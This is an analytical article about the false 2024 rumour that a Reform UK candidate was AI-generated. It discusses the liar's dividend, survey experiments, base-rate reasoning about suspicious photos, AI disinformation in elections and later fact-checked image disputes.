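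## What the episode shows about suspicion of AI and the liar's dividend

The rumour about Reform's candidates was a false AI accusation, which is a claim that a real person or a genuine recording is an AI fake. It is easy to confuse with the liar's dividend, because both depend on people knowing that fakes are easy to make. In *Deep Fakes*, the legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) used "liar's dividend" for a benefit to people who lie about their own conduct.

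Chesney and Citron described two ways of gaining the liar's dividend. Someone who faces a true accusation can produce altered audio or video that seems to contradict it, which is risky because others may expose the forgery. Or they can dismiss genuine audio or video as a deepfake, a highly realistic digital falsification. The second method needs no technical skill, only an audience that knows how good fakes have become. Chesney and Citron therefore expected the dividend to grow "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes.

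A liar's dividend requires true and damaging evidence, a false denial by the person it damages, and some gain from the denial. Matlock's case does not fit this definition because he was telling the truth when he denied the damaging claim that he did not exist. His accusers were right that somebody had altered his picture, but he admitted that.

The party's case is a little less clear, because its critics also complained, correctly, that voters could learn almost nothing about some of its candidates. Reform admitted to using "a few" paper candidates. That may have played down the number, but it did not fit the definition of the liar's dividend, because the party did not dismiss genuine evidence as fake.

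### Did the accusation help Reform?

A false accusation can help the party it targets. Once critics have wrongly claimed something as outlandish as a candidate being computer-generated, the party can remind people of the mistake whenever those critics complain again, even when they are right.

Some of what Matlock and Richard Tice said could serve this purpose. Fox News reported that Matlock told the Independent he was "enjoying the free publicity". On GB News he praised many of the journalists he had spoken to, but accused a few of "fake news" and said there was a "massive agenda" against his party. The next morning, according to AOL, he called the doubts "election interference" and a "complete witch hunt", although the claims went viral four days after the vote. Tice blamed "muppets" in the press and on social media, and accused "Lefties" of slander.

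Both men were answering a false claim, so neither was lying about the main point. But their language was broad enough to also dismiss the fair complaint that many pages on the party's website were blank. A supporter who heard that "lefties" had made up a story about fake candidates would have had little reason to ask why those pages were empty.

There is no good evidence that this happened, or that the episode had any lasting effect on how voters treat criticism of Reform. No known poll or experiment has tested either claim. The harm to Matlock is better documented. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, Stockwell told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that the rumours had led to online abuse of the candidate.

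The claim that Matlock's picture was AI-generated has also outlasted the claim that he did not exist. *The threat to democracy that wasn't?*, McLoughlin's academic chapter on the election, accepts that he was a paper candidate but calls his profile image "visibly AI-generated". The Prindle Institute, which publishes commentary on ethics, likewise treated an "AI-generated portrait" as fact, though this has not been established.

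### What experiments have found

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured the liar's dividend directly in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants saw a real story about one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, who had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Some read it as text and others watched a video.

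In four of the experiments, the politician then either gave no response or claimed that the story was fake. The researchers wrote two versions of this claim, one that appealed to uncertainty about what anyone can believe and one that blamed political opponents. Participants then rated how willing they would be to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

For text, the lie raised support by 0.17 standard deviations when the politician appealed to uncertainty and by 0.21 when the politician blamed opponents. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) In the first experiment, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even people who favoured the other party became somewhat more supportive.

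For video, only one of four comparisons showed a gain, with blaming opponents raising support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022. Schiff and colleagues could not tell why this result differed from the one in 2021. More participants had heard of deepfakes by then, but the congressional elections had also just taken place and may have sharpened party loyalties.

The effect may have little to do with AI, or even with fears of fake news. In one experiment, claims of misinformation earned politicians more support than an apology did, but their advantage over a plain denial, which politicians could make long before deepfakes existed, was small enough to be due to chance. The claims did not reduce trust in the media compared with saying nothing, but each participant saw only one or two of them, and years of such claims might reduce it.

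The experiments are a poor guide to Matlock's position because none used a still photograph and the politicians in them were denying something true. Schiff and colleagues do remark that politicians who rebut real deepfakes may get no "truth-teller's dividend" either. Matlock had a similar difficulty, since some people still doubted him after he told the truth.

Sudan offers a closer parallel. In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2026) distinguishes the liar's dividend from what she calls a "perceived AI deepfake", where members of the public reject genuine material as AI-made. Early in the civil war, supporters of the army spread the claim that Hemedti, the commander of the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that footage showing him alive was fake. In a survey by the fact-checking organisation Beam Reports, 47.4% of the 378 people who had seen a video of him after hearing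 he had died distrusted the video or were unsure about it.

A Sudanese politician who made the same argument for his own benefit met with much more distrust. In July 2023 Mubarak Ardol claimed that an embarrassing leaked recording of him was AI-generated. Mohamed examined 105 of the most-liked replies and found that 91.4% expressed distrust of his statement and 1.9% believed it. People who write popular replies are not a representative sample, so these percentages are weak evidence of Sudanese opinion in general. She argues that people judged the material largely by whether it suited what they already believed, and relied less on any skill at spotting fakes.

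Dislike of Reform may have worked the same way in July 2024, but nobody surveyed the people who shared the claims, and some of them were joking.

### How much an odd picture should count

People often mistake real photographs for AI images. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants did so 26% of the time on average, and 72% of the time for the most misleading photograph. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) reported an average of about 20%. At that rate, someone shown a real photograph of each of Reform's 609 candidates would mistake about 120 of the photographs for AI images.

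Both experiments asked people to look for fakes, which probably made them more suspicious than they would be while scrolling. But the people behind the viral posts about Matlock did much the same when they told readers to look at his hair. People also often mistake AI-generated images for real photographs. In the second experiment, participants did so with 42% of AI-generated everyday scenes. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) deliberately chose difficult pictures and found an average accuracy of 54%, barely better than guessing.

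Even a viewer who is right that a picture looks artificial has learned little about whether the candidate exists. The reason is the base rate, which is how common fictitious candidates are before anyone considers the picture. The following figures are invented to show how the reasoning works:

- 1 candidate in 10,000 is fictitious.
- Every fictitious candidate has an artificial-looking picture.
- 2% of real candidates also have one.

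Among 10,000 candidates, 1 fictitious candidate and about 200 real ones would then have such a picture. The chance that any one of these 201 is fictitious is:

1 ÷ (1 + 200) ≈ 0.5%

The picture has made it about fifty times more likely that the candidate is fictitious, and it is still very unlikely.

Absence from hustings is little further evidence that a candidate is fictitious. If fictitious candidates never attend and half of the 200 real candidates also stay away, the absentees are 1 fictitious candidate and 100 real ones, so the chance that an absent candidate is fictitious rises from 0.5% to about 1%. Half may be too low, because candidates with poor pictures are often not campaigning. If nine in ten real candidates stayed away, the chance would barely exceed 0.5%.

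The result depends heavily on the first figure, the assumed share of candidates who are fictitious. If that share were 1 in 100, or about six of Reform's candidates, the same picture would raise the chance that Matlock was fictitious to roughly a third. Someone who already thought Reform capable of fraud on that scale could reasonably have found his picture alarming, but there was little evidence for that belief. The only precedents that lawyers and their readers recalled in July 2024 were one conviction from 2017 and a shop mannequin. Other cases may have gone undetected, but nothing suggested a rate of 1 in 100.

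The second figure is also generous to the rumour, because a party inventing someone could have chosen a convincing face.

Proof that AI had edited the picture would not have supported the claim that the candidate was invented. Editing starts from a photograph, so signs of it suggest, if anything, that the candidate was real. Even a wholly AI-generated portrait may belong to a real candidate who had no suitable photograph.

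### AI in the 2024 campaign

Many people expected AI to cause trouble in the election. In a May 2024 YouGov poll that McLoughlin cites, 49% of respondents thought deepfake videos of politicians were likely to have a fair amount or a great deal of impact.

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, counted only 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the UK campaign, and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. It found no meaningful effect on the results, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). Stockwell, who works at the institute, later said more cautiously that there was "no conclusive evidence" of an effect. He gave two reasons: there was little such material compared with ordinary false statements, and the people who consumed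 it mostly agreed with it already.

The institute did find other harms. In The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024), its researchers described spikes in online harassment of the people the fakes targeted, and confusion among viewers about what was authentic.

In evidence to Parliament, Stockwell discussed the Reform rumour without naming Matlock or the party, and distinguished it from cases in which people had used AI to mislead. He blamed "persistent overspeculation and hyperbole" about AI threats for creating conditions in which conspiracy theories can thrive. This is plausible, given what the public expected, but he offered no evidence that such warnings had influenced the people who spread the rumour, and a strange picture and a missing candidate might have been enough to prompt it.

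If Stockwell is right, some of the advice that followed the affair was counterproductive. Burrows ended his article about Matlock by telling readers, "We need to become cynical." Cynicism protects people from fakes, but it also makes them quicker to reject what is real, and Chesney and Citron thought liars would exploit that. Mohamed notes a similar criticism, that games that teach players to recognise disinformation can make them more sceptical of everything without making them better at telling true from false.

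AI Steve, the openly AI candidate in Brighton Pavilion, used a chatbot to record questions from the public, and volunteers helped to turn them into policies. It came last of eight candidates with 179 votes, 0.3% of the total, according to UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of Brighton Pavilion on 4 July 2024*. McLoughlin puts Matlock and AI Steve in the same category of "AI candidate", but AI Steve is not a precedent for a party secretly inventing people, because voters in Brighton knew what they were being offered and there was a real man behind it.

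Later evidence is mixed. Synthetic images circulated in Canada's 2025 election, but most reached small audiences, according to *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025). The more realistic fabrications were rare but drew more engagement than most other political images. In the UK, Cooke (2026) reported a poll in which 16% of people said they had encountered political deepfakes more than five times over the period it covered. Such polls count whatever people took for deepfakes, and since people often misjudge real photographs, some of what they remembered was probably genuine.

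### Three disputes from 2026

People have since argued several times over whether Reform pictures were fake. In February 2026 Matt Goodwin, the party's candidate in the Gorton and Denton by-election, posted a photograph of himself outside a house covered in Reform placards. A Facebook post then showed the house without them, and its caption, supposedly by the owner, accused him of having "photoshopped" them in. Full Fact's *No, Reform UK did not edit an image of a house* concluded that the Facebook picture was the edited one. The door handle in Goodwin's photograph matched the one on Google Street View, while the Facebook picture showed a different door. As with Matlock, people falsely accused Reform of fabrication, but this time somebody seems to have faked evidence to support the accusation.

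The dispute in Makerfield that June came much closer to a liar's dividend. A picture showed people with Reform election material beside a man whose sign said he would rather vote for Jimmy Savile, the serial sex abuser, than Labour. A second version replaced the sign with a banner of the Reform candidate. The Reform MP Lee Anderson shared this version as "the original picture" and mocked people for falling for the other. Full Fact's *Row over ‘Jimmy Savile’ banner images in Makerfield by-election* (2026) established that the second version was the fake.

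Here the damaging evidence appears to have been true, and politicians from the party it damaged falsely denied it. The case combines both of Chesney and Citron's methods, because an altered picture was the reason given for calling a genuine one fake. But Anderson may have believed what he posted, in which case he was mistaken, not lying. Any gain was probably short-lived, because he deleted the post within hours and a Reform councillor in the picture apologised for posing beside the sign. Many other posts repeating the false version were still up when Full Fact published its article, though.

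Siwei Lyu, the forensics expert whom Full Fact consulted, found signs of AI editing in the second picture, such as garbled text and a blurred logo. He could say only that he had found no evidence that the first was fake. Forensic checks can sometimes prove that somebody altered a picture, but finding no traces of editing does not prove that the picture is unaltered. The councillor's apology was better evidence that the first picture was real than anything in the file.

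A watermark can give firmer evidence that an image was altered. In April 2026 somebody edited a campaign photograph of the Reform MP Sarah Pochin so that the supporters standing with her, who had appeared to be white, appeared to be Asian. Full Fact's *Fake AI-edited image of Reform UK MP Sarah Pochin circulates online* (2026) reported that the altered picture contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to their output. The watermark showed that somebody had used Google's tools, but identifying what they had changed required Pochin's original photograph.

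A missing watermark means much less, because not every AI tool adds one. Google has announced partnerships with Nvidia and OpenAI to extend watermarking to more tools, according to *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026). For now, even professional fact-checkers are often unsure whether AI was used. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues reviewed 112 Full Fact articles, published between January 2025 and March 2026, in which AI was a possible explanation. Only 33 stated unequivocally that AI had been used, and another 13 called it almost certain or used similar words.

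A watermark might have settled whether an AI tool had altered Matlock's tie, but it would not have shown whether he existed. Even a picture with no sign of tampering would not have proved that, since a fraudster could put a genuine photograph of anyone on a leaflet under an invented name. To show that a candidate exists, somebody has to find the person and confirm that they are the one who was nominated.
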